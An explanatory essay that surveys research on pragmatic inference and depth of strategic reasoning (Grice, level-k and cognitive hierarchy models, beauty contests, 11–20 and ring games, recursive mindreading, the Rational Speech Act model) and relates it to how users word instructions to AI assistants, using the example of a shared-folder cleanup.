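# How deeply users model an AI's interpretation of their instructions, and what assistants should assume

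## What does it mean to model how someone will interpret you?

People who give an instruction rarely spell out everything they want. They choose their words partly by guessing how the listener will interpret them, and the listener fills the gaps partly by guessing why the speaker chose those words. Philosophers and linguists study this mutual guessing as part of pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their sentences. Economists study similar guessing in games, where a player's best move depends on what the other players will do. This guessing matters for AI assistants because users instruct them in everyday language and can be wrong about how an assistant will interpret an instruction.

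Suppose a user asks an assistant to "clean up the shared folder before Friday's audit". An assistant that reads literally considers only what the words say, not why the user chose them. Without violating the instruction, it deletes the duplicates, the old drafts and some three-year-old invoices that nobody has opened since, and finishes on Thursday.

An assistant that reads pragmatically also considers the context and what the user could have said instead. The user could have written "by Thursday night" but mentioned an audit. This suggests that auditors will look in the folder, and auditors need records. So the assistant keeps the invoices, puts them where a stranger would find them, and archives the drafts instead of deleting them.

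Which assistant does better depends on which kind of reader the user had in mind while typing. There are four combinations of assistant and imagined reader.

| | The assistant reads literally | The assistant reads pragmatically |
|---|---|---|
| **The user expects a literal reader** | Match: the user lists what to delete and what to keep, and the assistant does that | Mismatch: the assistant finds hints in wording that the user did not intend as hints |
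| **The user expects a pragmatic reader** | Mismatch: the user leaves out what seems obvious, and the assistant does not supply it | Match: a short request is enough |

Suppose a user expects the assistant to read pragmatically, but it reads literally. The user doesn't write "keep the invoices", because a sensible colleague wouldn't need to be told, and by Friday the assistant has deleted them. In the opposite case, the user expects a literal reader, mentions the audit only to specify the date, and assumes the assistant will do nothing the message doesn't ask for. But the assistant reads pragmatically and takes the audit to be the purpose of the job, so it sorts everything by financial year and renames the files, which breaks every link that colleagues had saved.

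Users could avoid the first kind of accident by always writing for a literal reader, but that takes effort. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) describes a trade-off between clarity and conciseness, in which a speaker who trusts the listener to draw the right inferences can say less. The paper simulates speakers and listeners in the same four pairings as the table.

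### Grice's account of what goes unsaid

The best-known account of how listeners get from a speaker's words to the speaker's meaning is the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice saw conversation as a joint activity with a purpose that both sides accept. His cooperative principle is that speakers contribute what that purpose requires at each stage. He grouped more specific maxims into four categories. Speakers give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), stay relevant (Relation), and are clear, brief and orderly (Manner). Grice held that people expect the same of practical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, "rather than two or six".

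In his example, a driver standing beside a stopped car tells a passer-by that it is out of petrol, and the passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has said only where a garage is. But the answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut or had nothing to sell, so the driver concludes that the garage is, or at least may be, open and has petrol. Implicature is Grice's term for what a speaker conveys in this way without saying it. Speakers can also cancel an implicature. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), the passer-by adds "but I don't know whether it is open", and the suggestion disappears without contradiction. The user with the folder could do the same by adding that the audit is only a deadline.

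Grice counts an unstated thought as a conversational implicature only if three conditions hold. The listener is entitled to presume that the speaker is cooperating. The speaker's words are consistent with that presumption only if the speaker has the unstated thought. And the speaker believes that the listener can work this out.

That last condition makes what a speaker implicates depend on what the speaker believes about the listener. A user who takes the assistant for a literal reader does not expect it to infer anything unstated, so on Grice's definition this user implicates nothing by mentioning the audit. The user may still want the invoices kept, in which case an assistant that keeps them has guessed that wish correctly, without any hint from the user.

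Writing carefully for a literal reader can mislead a pragmatic one. Grice noted that surplus information may mislead hearers because they look for some particular point in it. For example, a user might add "do not delete the invoices" to be safe. A literal reader would leave the invoices alone and infer nothing about the other files, but a pragmatic reader may wonder why the user singled out invoices and conclude that the contracts can be deleted.

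Most of Grice's examples are statements, while the folder request is an instruction. He wrote that his scheme was too narrow and needed extending to talk that influences or directs what others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* notes that his technical term strictly covers only what people convey by saying that something is the case, but that what they convey through questions and commands is similar in many important ways. Someone who hears "Could you close the door?" normally closes the door rather than answering "yes". This similarity matters more than the strict definition for the study of instructions.

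One more serious objection to the theory is that Grice's recipe yields too many implicatures. People who hear "some athletes smoke" infer that not all athletes do. The usual explanation is that a cooperative speaker who could have made the stronger claim would have made it. But "several athletes smoke" is also a stronger claim, and hardly anyone who hears "some" concludes that "several" is false. The recipe works only if the listener already knows which alternatives are relevant. The same problem arises with the folder request. The user did not write "delete", "archive" or "reorganise", and the maxims do not determine which of these omissions the assistant should draw conclusions from.

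*Implicature* also objects that there are normally many ways to be cooperative, so the words seldom force a single conclusion. The mention of an audit is equally relevant whether the user wants the auditors to find everything easily or wants certain files gone before the auditors arrive. To choose between these readings, an assistant needs to know something about this user and this office, not just about conversation in general. Grice partly allowed for this by including context and background knowledge in his list of what a listener relies on. But the list also includes the assumption that both sides have that knowledge and know that they share it. An assistant that has never seen last year's emails about the audit may lack that knowledge, and the user may not realise it.

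The same entry objects that people in conversation often have opposing aims, as a defendant and a prosecutor do. This objection is weaker here because someone who asks an assistant to tidy a folder normally wants it to succeed.

### Steps of reasoning

A step of reasoning is one act of working out what the other person will do or understand. Steps can sit inside one another, since the other person may be doing some working out too. With the folder, the ladder goes like this:

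- No steps: the user says what they want. They want a clean folder, so they type "clean up the shared folder" and give no thought to the reader.
- One step: the user asks what a reader who goes only by the words would do, sees that the invoices are at risk, and types "keep the invoices" as well.
- Two steps: the assistant works out why a user who thinks about readers would have chosen this message over the others available. A user who cared only about the date had a plainer way to give it, so the audit probably matters.
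- Three steps: the user foresees that the assistant will reason in this way, and relies on it. They mention the audit, leave the invoices out, and so choose their words for someone who is working out why they chose them.

A user who expects the assistant to read instructions literally is reasoning one step deep. Expecting a pragmatic reading takes three steps, because the user has to imagine an assistant that is itself imagining a user.

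In principle, there is no limit to how many levels of intention a speaker can have. Grice's theory of meaning already involves nested intentions. A person who tells you to do something intends you to form the intention of doing it, partly because you recognise that they want you to. In 1972 the philosopher Stephen Schiffer showed how hard it is to stop there. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Paul Grice* adapts from him, Alice sings badly so that Bob will leave the room. She wants Bob to realise that she wants him gone, and to leave for that reason. But she also wants him to believe, wrongly, that she intended the noise alone to drive him out. Schiffer denied that Alice *means* that Bob should leave, since she is hiding one of her intentions. If the theory then requires Bob to recognise that intention as well, we can construct a new example in which Alice hides an intention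 one level higher, and so on without end.

Schiffer's own remedy was common knowledge, meaning that both people know the speaker's intentions, know that they both know, and so on without limit. They only need to learn of the intentions in a way that lets either of them derive any further level on demand, so neither has to hold infinitely many thoughts. People in practice derive only a few levels as they need them, according to the encyclopedia entry, and experiments are needed to determine how many.

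### Three numbering schemes

Researchers number these steps in different ways. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveys the level-k model for economists. In this model, a level-0 player does not reason about the others, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, and a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1. The survey stresses that level-0 players need not exist, since level 0 may only be how a level-1 player imagines other people. Similarly, a user can write for a literal reader even when the assistant is not one. Level-k models of communication often start from literal meaning too, with a level-0 sender who tells the truth and a level-0 receiver who believes it.

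The Rational Speech Act model restates Grice's idea in terms of probability. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the basic version, in which a literal listener (L0) knows only which situations each expression is true of. A speaker (S1) favours words that take little effort to say and will lead this listener to the right conclusion. A pragmatic listener (L1) infers from the speaker's choice what the speaker had in mind. Naszádi and colleagues use the same chain but call the pragmatic listener L2 and the speaker who anticipates that listener S3.

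Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, write about robots that learn a person's goal by watching the person act. Their chain starts with the literal human (H0), who simply pursues the goal. The literal robot (R0) infers the goal by assuming that the human is doing just that. The pedagogic human (H1) acts to teach the literal robot the goal, and the pedagogic robot (R1) assumes that the human is teaching in this way.

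| Nested steps | Level-k model | Rational Speech Act model | Literal and pedagogic human and robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | level 0 | literal listener (L0) | literal human (H0) |
| 1 | level 1 | speaker (S1) | literal robot (R0) |
| 2 | level 2 | pragmatic listener (L1 or L2) | pedagogic human (H1) |
| 3 | level 3 | speaker who expects a pragmatic listener (S3) | pedagogic robot (R1) |

The same number therefore stands for different depths. A "1" means one step for a level-1 player or the speaker S1, two steps for the pragmatic listener L1 or the pedagogic human, and three for the pedagogic robot. Milli and Dragan add that the literal level in their own numbering can be at any depth, provided the pedagogic level comes next.

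The word "literal" also has different meanings here. The literal listener makes no inference about the speaker, whereas the literal robot infers what the human wants and is literal only because it assumes the human is not trying to teach it anything. Entries at the same level in the table are not necessarily equal achievements either, because the starting points differ. Level 0 in a number game is often a random guess, while level 0 in conversation already includes knowing the language.

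Observers also can't always infer someone's depth from their behavior. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a game in which players divide a total and the best reply to any claim is to claim the rest. If a level 0 player claims 30 out of 100, a level 1 player claims 70 and a level 2 player claims 30, so an observer who sees a claim of 30 cannot tell level 0 from level 2. The folder request is ambiguous in the same way, because the user may have typed those few words without thinking about the reader, or may have thought three steps ahead and trusted the assistant to follow.

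## How many steps do people reason ahead in strategic games, and why do they stop?

A short request does not show how far ahead the user thought. Economists measure depth of reasoning with games in which each further step leads to a different choice, so a player's choice indicates how many steps they took. Players usually compete in these games, whereas a user and an assistant want the same thing. But the games give the clearest counts of nested steps, and they let experimenters vary the stakes, the opponent, or what a player knows about the opponent.

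### The beauty contest

In the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, usually two-thirds. Players who give no thought to the others might pick anything, so a group of them would average about 50. A player who expects this picks two-thirds of 50, which is about 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22. Further steps give 15, 10, and so on towards 0. The only equilibrium, where nobody can do better by switching, is for everyone to choose 0.

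Players can also reach 0 without assuming that anyone chooses carelessly. The average cannot exceed 100, so the winning number cannot exceed 67. If everyone realises this, the winning number cannot exceed 44, and repeating the argument lowers the limit to 30 and eventually towards 0. These numbers differ from those reached by starting with careless players, which matters when trying to infer a player's reasoning from a single choice.

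The economist Rosemarie Nagel published the classic experiment on this game in 1995. In the first round of the two-thirds version, the average choice was 36.73, and choices bunched near 33 and 22, the numbers that one and two steps produce. Hardly anyone chose a number near 0. Avoiding 0 was sensible, because two-thirds of 36.73 is about 24, so a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost to one who stopped at 22. Alaoui and Penta note in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2014) that later experiments found similar bunching, and that the bunches move down when the fraction is smaller.

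In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report an average of 36.56 among 72 students at the University of Virginia, almost the same as Nagel's three decades earlier. Each student also sent a teammate a suggested number and one message arguing for it. This was the only way to influence the teammate, so students had reason to explain their thinking. Research assistants judged the smallest number of steps that each message required. Thirteen messages required no steps, 31 required one, 16 required two, and the other 12 were unclear. No message required three steps. On a more generous reading, which also took the suggested number into account, 12 students could have taken three or four.

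### How common is each level?

The level-k model describes these choices as a ladder on which each level makes the best reply to the level below. It has an odd feature. A level-2 player is certain that everyone else is at level 1, although this player must have thought about level 0 to get that far. Camerer, Ho and Chong dropped this assumption in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004). In their model, a player at any level expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts:

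f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (and 0! is 1), and τ is the average number of steps, the only number to estimate. Level k's share is τ/k times the share of the level below, so high levels quickly become rare. If τ is 1.5, there are 1.5 times as many level-1 players as level-0 players, but only half as many level-3 players as level-2 players.

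A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the lower groups and assumes nobody else is at level k or above. The player therefore estimates the share at level h as f(h) divided by the sum of f(0) to f(k−1). If people reason 1.5 steps on average, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. In the beauty contest, this player expects an average guess of 40 and so picks 27 rather than 22.

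| Level | Share of players if the average is 1.5 steps | Choice in the level-k model | Choice in the cognitive hierarchy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.5% | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 15 | 24 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 10 | 23 |
| 5 or more | 1.9% | 7 or less | about 22 |

Camerer and colleagues reported that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fits the data from many games. At that average, four players in five take two steps or fewer. The deeper players don't guess close to 0, because they expect others to reason less deeply. The predicted average guess is about 33.5, near the 36.73 that Nagel observed. But a formula can match a group's average without describing how any member thinks, so researchers needed games that could identify each player's level.

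### Games that separate the levels

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) had people play a series of two-person guessing games. Players earned more the closer they came to a target, which was their partner's guess multiplied by a known number. The multipliers and the permitted ranges changed from game to game. A single guess could come from many lines of thought, but a series of guesses can reveal a player's level, because each level leads to its own sequence of exact numbers out of hundreds of possible ones. Of 88 subjects who played 16 games, 43 matched one type's exact guesses in at least seven. Twenty of these were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, while eight played the equilibrium. The guesses of the other 45 fit no type as clearly.

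Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a simpler test, the 11–20 game. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Someone who ignores the opponent asks for 20, the largest sure amount. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on. In the original experiment, 12% of players chose 19 (one step), 30% chose 18 (two steps) and 32% chose 17 (three steps). According to *General Social Agents* (2025), Arad and Rubinstein concluded from this game and two variants that their players were a mixture of levels 0 to 3 and people who chose at random. When Goeree, Louis and Zhang ran the game in 2018, 28% chose 19, 40% chose 18 and 11% chose 17. The most common choice was therefore three steps in the first experiment and two in the second.

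Both of these tests need an assumption about what level 0 does. Kneeland (2015) avoided that assumption with the ring game, which Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) explain in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*. Four players sit in a ring, and each player's earnings depend on their own action and the next player's, where player 4 is followed by player 1. Player 4 has one action that pays best whatever player 1 does.

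Playing well therefore takes a different depth of reasoning in each position. Player 4 only has to be rational, choosing what pays best given what they believe. Player 3 also has to believe that player 4 is rational. Player 2 has to believe that player 3 believes this, and player 1 needs one further layer. Kneeland had people play in every position in two games that differed only in player 4's earnings. A player 1 who reasons all the way around the ring changes their choice between the games, while one who stops earlier has no reason to. More than nine in ten subjects were rational, 71% also believed that others were, 44% reached the third layer and 22% reached the fourth.

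These shares rest on the assumption that people change their choice only when they see a reason to. But Chen and colleagues cite Lim and Xiong (2016), who gave people two identical ring games and found that more than three-quarters of them changed at least one choice. Some of the apparent depth of reasoning in Kneeland's data may therefore be inconsistent choice.

### Does a person have one depth?

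There is only weak evidence that depth of reasoning is a stable trait, such that someone who takes two steps in one game takes about two in the next. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) found only limited persistence across two families of games. Cerigioni and colleagues (2019) measured a correlation of 0.10 between people's levels in ring games and in beauty contests. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues with 72 students, the correlation between choices in the beauty contest and in a variant of the 11–20 game was about zero (−0.02).

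That variant also shows how much an estimate depends on the assumed level 0. Goeree and colleagues created it by putting the numbers in ten boxes in a row. The bonus now goes to the player who picks the box immediately to the left of the opponent's. 20 stays in the rightmost box, but the other numbers run down from 19 on the far left to 11. The best reply to 20 is now 11, the best reply to 11 is 12, and 19 takes nine steps to reach. Yet most people choose 19 or 20. On the standard assumption that level 0 picks 20, everyone who chooses 19 is reasoning nine steps ahead.

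The messages suggest that most students who proposed 19 or 20 wanted a safe payment, since 34 of the 47 mentioned securing one. Among students whose messages showed no strategic reasoning, only 39% picked 20, and another 26% picked 19. The best reply to that mixture is 19. If the mixture is used as the starting point, instead of assuming that non-strategic players all pick 20, then 19 drops from level 9 to level 1, and 20 becomes level 2.

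Estimates from the beauty contest, where players try to guess two-thirds of the average number chosen, also depend on what researchers assume about unthinking players, though less strongly. The students who stated what they expected of unthinking players put the average at about 58, not 50. Starting from 58, one step of reasoning leads to 38 and two steps to 26. A researcher who assumes 50 would expect 33 and 22 instead, and so will misjudge how many steps some players took.

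The messages allow a comparison that does not assume a level 0. The table shows how many of the 72 students wrote messages that required at least a given number of steps.

| Game | None | One | Two | Three | Four | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds beauty contest | 13 | 31 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 11–20 game, numbers in order | 16 | 15 | 17 | 9 | 2 | 13 |
| 11–20 game, numbers rearranged as above | 34 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

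The same people reasoned further when the numbers were in order. They always played that version last of the three 11–20 games, so practice may account for part of the difference. Levels inferred from the messages did correlate weakly between the beauty contest and the rearranged game, at 0.26 or 0.27 depending on how generously the assistants read the messages. With so few people, that correlation could be chance.

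A much larger study suggests that estimates also vary because how people reason depends on the game. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people in 2,416 games, each with two players and two options per player. They trained a neural network to predict the choices, then scored simpler theories on a scale from random guessing (0%) to the network's accuracy (100%). Equilibrium play scored 24%. A model in which people take one step of reasoning, make random errors and dislike risk scored 82%. When the researchers let the depth of reasoning, the size of the errors, and beliefs about other people's errors vary from game to game, the score rose to 97%.

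But a model that fixed everyone at two steps and let only the errors and the beliefs about errors vary scored 96%. Letting depth vary as well barely improved the score. In these games, people differ from one game to the next mainly in how reliably they find the best reply, and less in how many steps they consider, so a hard game makes their reasoning look shallower than it is. Each game offers only two options, so a single choice is weak evidence of how many steps someone took, and the result may not carry over to games that allow more steps. Still, it is a reason not to read every crude choice as a failure to think about the other side.

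In these experiments, most people take one or two steps in an unfamiliar game, some take none, and few show more than three. This is a rough description of groups. It is harder to give a precise number for an individual, because the estimate for any one person depends on the game and on what the researcher assumes about level 0.

### Unable to go on, or expecting others to stop?

A player who picks 22 in the beauty contest may be unable to reason any further, or may see the whole chain down to 0 and judge, correctly, that the others won't follow it. The choice therefore shows only the minimum number of steps the player can reason ahead. The same distinction applies to users who write instructions for a literal reader. Those who do so because further steps are too hard will keep doing so with any assistant, but those who do so because they expect the assistant to be literal can learn to expect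 something else.

In Alaoui and Penta's model, people adjust how many steps ahead they reason, as if weighing the benefit of one more step against the effort. The model separates the number of steps a player understands from the number the player acts on. Players stop one step above where they expect their opponent to stop, unless the opponent seems to think further than they do, in which case they act on every step they understand.

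To test this, the two economists had 120 students in Barcelona play a version of the 11–20 game in which both players get 10 extra tokens for a tie. This change removes a loop in the original game, where the best reply to 11 is to go back up to 20. Half the students knew whether their opponent studied humanities or maths and sciences, and the other half knew whether their opponent had scored high or low on a set of logic puzzles. The bonus for undercutting was either 20 or 80 tokens.

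The larger bonus lowered the average choice in every condition, by between 0.5 and 1.4. The opponent had a smaller effect. With the small bonus, science students and high scorers averaged 17.3 against their own group and 17.7 against the other group. They averaged 18.0 against a number that someone in the other group had chosen when playing a member of that same group. The 17.3 and 18.0 averages differ clearly, but 17.7 is hard to distinguish from either. Humanities students and low scorers hardly reacted to the opponent's label, and with the large bonus the expected differences disappeared for everyone.

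Alaoui and Penta conclude that higher stakes make people think further, but part of the effect may come simply from the change in payments. Suppose a student thinks the opponent has a 40% chance of choosing 19, a 50% chance of choosing 18 and a 10% chance of choosing 17. With the small bonus, 18 earns 31 tokens on average and 17 earns 28, so the student picks 18. With the large bonus, 18 earns 55 and 17 earns 58, so the student switches to 17 without thinking any further. The response to the opponent's label can't be explained this way, because the payments stay the same. It shows that at least some people use fewer steps of reasoning than they could when they expect their opponent to reason less.

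Stopping early also earned players more. Someone who understood the game perfectly and assumed that everyone else did too would choose 11, the equilibrium. That choice earned the least in nearly every condition, and the best choices were 17 and 18.

### Evidence from choices that make no sense as best replies

Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, reanalyzed Kneeland's ring-game data to look for people who think about how others think but do not trust them to be rational. Their idea is easiest to see with two players who play two games. Player 2's payoffs are the same in both games, and player 1's options keep the same payoffs but get new labels. If player 2 thinks player 1 picks labels without any method, player 2 has no reason to play the two games differently. But if player 2 thinks player 1 has a method, even a silly one such as choosing any row that contains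 the lucky number 6, player 2 will expect player 1's choice to change with the labels and may need to change their own choice too.

A player 2 who fully trusts player 1's rationality must make one particular pair of choices. If player 2 changes their choice in a different way that still fits some belief about player 1's method, they have considered how player 1 thinks without fully trusting player 1 to think well. On this measure, 12% of the subjects reasoned one level deep about whether players have a method, 22% two levels, 28% three levels and 38% at least four. Among those who reached four levels, 54% relied on other people's rationality for fewer levels. Of the people the usual measure places at one or two levels, 47% could reason further.

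Some of these changes could be noise, since people change their choices even between identical ring games. Friedenberg and colleagues checked this by simulating players who make random mistakes, but the simulations did not reproduce the pattern. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, then ran a new experiment designed for this question. To avoid overstating the gap, they assumed that each subject had the most trust in others' rationality, and did the least thinking about others' methods, that the subject's choices allowed. At least 60% of subjects still showed a gap between the two, and these subjects earned more on average than the rest. Limited ability does not explain why they stopped relying on other people's rationality.

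### Opponents who never stop

Another approach is to remove doubt about the opponent. Chen and colleagues had 299 students in Taiwan play ring games and two-person guessing games, once against computer players and once against choices that other students had made. The students learned that the computers try to earn as much as possible, expect everyone else to do the same, and believe everyone knows this about them, but not what the computers would choose. A student who could follow the reasoning to the end therefore had no reason to stop early against the computers.

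More students played the equilibrium against the computers than against other people's choices, and their levels were higher overall and steadier. Against computers, 38% had the same level in both kinds of game, 6 percentage points more than if the two levels had been unrelated. There was no such difference against human choices. The 6-point gain is small, but students' rankings were more consistent. In a random pair of students, the one who reasoned further in the first game was more than three times as likely to reason further in the second as to reason less far. Part of the instability described earlier therefore comes from people's changing guesses about each other.

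Beliefs about opponents explain only part of this, since many students still fell short of the equilibrium against opponents they knew to be rational. Students who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and on a task that required planning backwards from the end, tended to show higher levels of reasoning. Short-term memory made no measurable difference. Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2020) in which each person played both sides of a two-person beauty contest and kept both sides' winnings. Players didn't have to guess what an opponent would do, but 69% still missed the best answer. In a sequential version of the ring game, Jin (2021) found that about half of the players at the second and third levels had reached the limit of their ability.

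Most people seem able to work out a single best reply. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), which is mainly about people playing against language models, includes a control task in which subjects knew how the programmed players would behave. In a nine-player beauty contest of this kind, 59 of 72 people gave the best reply. People find it hard to chain such replies together when no one tells them where the chain starts or ends.

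Some people also cannot predict their opponents at all. The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models both assume that players think everyone else reasons fewer steps ahead than they do. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, asked what happens when players believe that their opponent is rational but cannot predict what a rational opponent will do. Participants chose a move in each of two games and then put a value on each game. The first game was worth more than the second to anyone who could predict the opponent. In the second, the opponent had one obviously best move, so their choice was easy to predict. Valuing the second game at least as highly as the first therefore showed that a participant could not predict the opponent in the first.

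About half of the choices pointed to difficulty in predicting the opponent, rising to 64% among players who believed the opponent was rational. Roughly 70% behaved the same way whether they faced an undergraduate or a doctoral student in economics. So recognising that someone is clever does not tell people what that person will do. Similarly, a user who thinks an assistant is very capable may be no better at predicting how it will interpret a request.

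These findings are consistent with both explanations. Expectations about others explain much of the stopping, perhaps most of it among people who reason well. But a substantial minority, and in some tests a majority, cannot complete the chain of reasoning even when their own ability is the only limit.

### Thoughts about thoughts

People might do better with stories than with numbers. Some psychologists have argued that "recursive mindreading", thinking about what one person thinks another person thinks, is an exception to the usual limits. In their tests, most adults correctly answered questions with four or five nested thoughts, and a minority managed six to eight. Theories of communication such as Grice's have relied on this ability, because they hold that a speaker's meaning involves intentions about intentions.

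Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive “Mindreading” Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, found a flaw in those tests. People could often get the right answer after following only part of the chain. In one nine-level question, 14 of the 16 ways to cut the chain short gave the same answer as the full chain. The number of possibilities also grows fast, so that an onlooker watching two people play hide-and-seek between two places has four possible thoughts to consider at the first level, but 64 by the fifth.

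The researchers therefore wrote new stories in which the characters hold more distinct beliefs, so that most shortcuts lead to a wrong answer. In one, a boy's drawing moves from a box to a bush, then under a car, then into the house, and each family member sees a different part of this sequence. The question is where the boy thinks his sister thinks their mother thinks their father thinks their grandmother thinks the drawing is. People chose from seven answers and could still see the story as they did so.

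People answered 80% of the fifth-level questions correctly on the old stories but 17% on the new ones, where guessing would give about 14%. A $4 bonus made no difference. In a second study, new participants got 15% right. Another group was offered £10 for a perfect score, encouraged to take their time and use pen and paper, and given a strategy of starting with the innermost thought and adding one person at a time. They got 45% right. Because they received all the help at once, it's unclear which part worked, but the earlier bonus result suggests that a little money alone does not.

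Even with this help, most people answered both stories correctly only at the first and second levels. Expecting a pragmatic reader takes three steps, which is about where performance in these stories starts to fail. The comparison is loose, because a conversation has two parties and the stories have five, and people in conversation rarely have to spell the steps out. Still, the results make it unlikely that people routinely work through long chains of "she thinks that I think" when they phrase a request.

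### A shortcut past the nesting

However, people do coordinate, and in theory some coordination takes more than a few steps of reasoning. In a standard example, two generals will win only if they attack together. To be sure that both will attack, they need common knowledge of the plan, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. Schiffer proposed this unlimited chain as a remedy for hidden intentions.

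In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose that people recognize common knowledge without working through each level of "I know that you know". When two people see something happen and each can see the other watching, both treat it as public. As Schiffer suggested, they can then work out deeper levels only when they need them.

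In the first of their two studies, 60 people read short stories about two acquaintances. In one version, both are standing in the garden when a car crashes in front of them. In another, only one sees the crash, and the other hears about it from a roommate, who mentions that the first acquaintance saw it. Readers rated how certain they were that a character held various beliefs.

When the crash was public, readers' average certainty was 88% for the crash itself. It fell to 76% for a belief with two layers of knowing about knowing, then barely changed, at 74% for four layers and 73% for six. If readers had built these beliefs layer by layer, their certainty should have fallen much more steeply. They rated the nested beliefs far lower when only one character knew about the other.

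The researchers also showed readers a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could follow, and asked whether the character would be justified in believing it. In the public version, 63% said yes, compared with 23% when the knowledge was one-sided. A second study replaced the stories with cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. When the guards could see each other, 90% accepted the 18-layer belief, and 18% did when bookshelves hid the guards from each other. These are judgements about fictional characters, and the researchers did not test whether people use the same shortcut when they have to coordinate themselves.

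With this shortcut, people tend to treat what each side knows separately as something both sides know they share. Even when neither guard could see the other, viewers rated their certainty about nested beliefs at 30% to 36%, although nothing in the cartoon supported those beliefs. Similarly, two colleagues who have both read last year's emails about the audit may assume that each knows the other has read them. The mistake is larger with an assistant that has never seen the emails, because the user counts on knowledge the assistant does not have.

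## How many steps do people use when they communicate?

Unlike players in the beauty contest, who compete, a speaker and a listener succeed or fail together. Researchers use reference games to count the steps of reasoning between such partners. The speaker and listener see the same few objects, and the speaker chooses a message from a short fixed list to get the listener to pick a particular object. Because both know what else the speaker could have sent, a researcher can calculate which object a listener would pick after no steps of reasoning, one step or two.

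### The Rational Speech Act model in numbers

Suppose the objects are a red square, a red circle and a green triangle, and the speaker may send only "red", "green", "circle" or "triangle". There is no message for "square". The speaker sends "red".

The Rational Speech Act model works out the listener's answer in three stages:

- Literal listener: L0(o | m) ∝ P(o) if message m is true of object o, and 0 if it is not
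- Speaker: S1(m | o) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(o | m) − cost(m)])
- Pragmatic listener: L2(o | m) ∝ S1(m | o) × P(o)

L0(o | m) is the probability that the literal listener picks object o after receiving message m, and the other two lines work the same way. P(o) is the probability, before any message is sent, that the speaker means o. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1. α sets how strongly the speaker prefers better messages. At 0, the speaker picks at random among the true messages, and at very high values always sends the best one. If α is 1 and all messages take the same effort, the speaker chooses each message in proportion to the literal listener's chance of picking the right object after receiving it.

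In the example, if all three objects were equally likely at the start, a literal listener who receives "red" gives the square and the circle 50% each. A speaker who means the square can only send "red". A speaker who means the circle can send "red", which works half the time, or "circle", which always works. With α at 1, this speaker sends "red" one time in three. "Red" is therefore three times as likely to come from a speaker who means the square, so the pragmatic listener gives the square 75% and the circle 25%. With α at 2, the square gets 83%, and if the speaker always sends the best message, it gets 100%.

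A listener can also favour the square with less thought, by assuming that the speaker picks at random among the true messages. Such a speaker would send "red" every time for the square but only half the time for the circle, so the square is twice as likely as the circle. *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) includes this listener as L1. L1 takes one step because it considers what the speaker could have sent, but not whether the speaker was thinking about the listener.

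To tell one step from two, researchers need a harder display, such as a red circle, a red triangle and a blue circle with the same four messages. Suppose the speaker sends "red". Each red object has two true messages, so L1 gives each a 50% chance. But a speaker who thinks about the listener has less reason to send "red" for the triangle, because "triangle" would identify it for certain, while "circle" could mean either circle. "Red" therefore points to the red circle. Researchers call the first kind of display simple and the second complex.

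| Listener | Steps | Red square in the simple display | Red circle in the complex display |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, reads literally | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| L1, expects a speaker who picks any true message | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| L2, expects an informative speaker (α = 1) | 2 | 75% | 60% |
| L2, expects a speaker who always sends the best message | 2 | 100% | 100% |

### A close fit and a simpler explanation

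Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the model in 2012 with an online experiment in which each person answered one question. Some people bet on which word they would use for an object, and others, acting as listeners, bet on which object a word referred to. The correlation between the model's predictions and the listeners' bets was 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues found in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (2021) that most of the questions could not test the theory. In about a third, the word fitted only one object. In about 40%, no amount of reasoning could settle which object the speaker meant. Reasoning about the speaker led to a single best answer in only about 17%, and those questions were of the complex kind.

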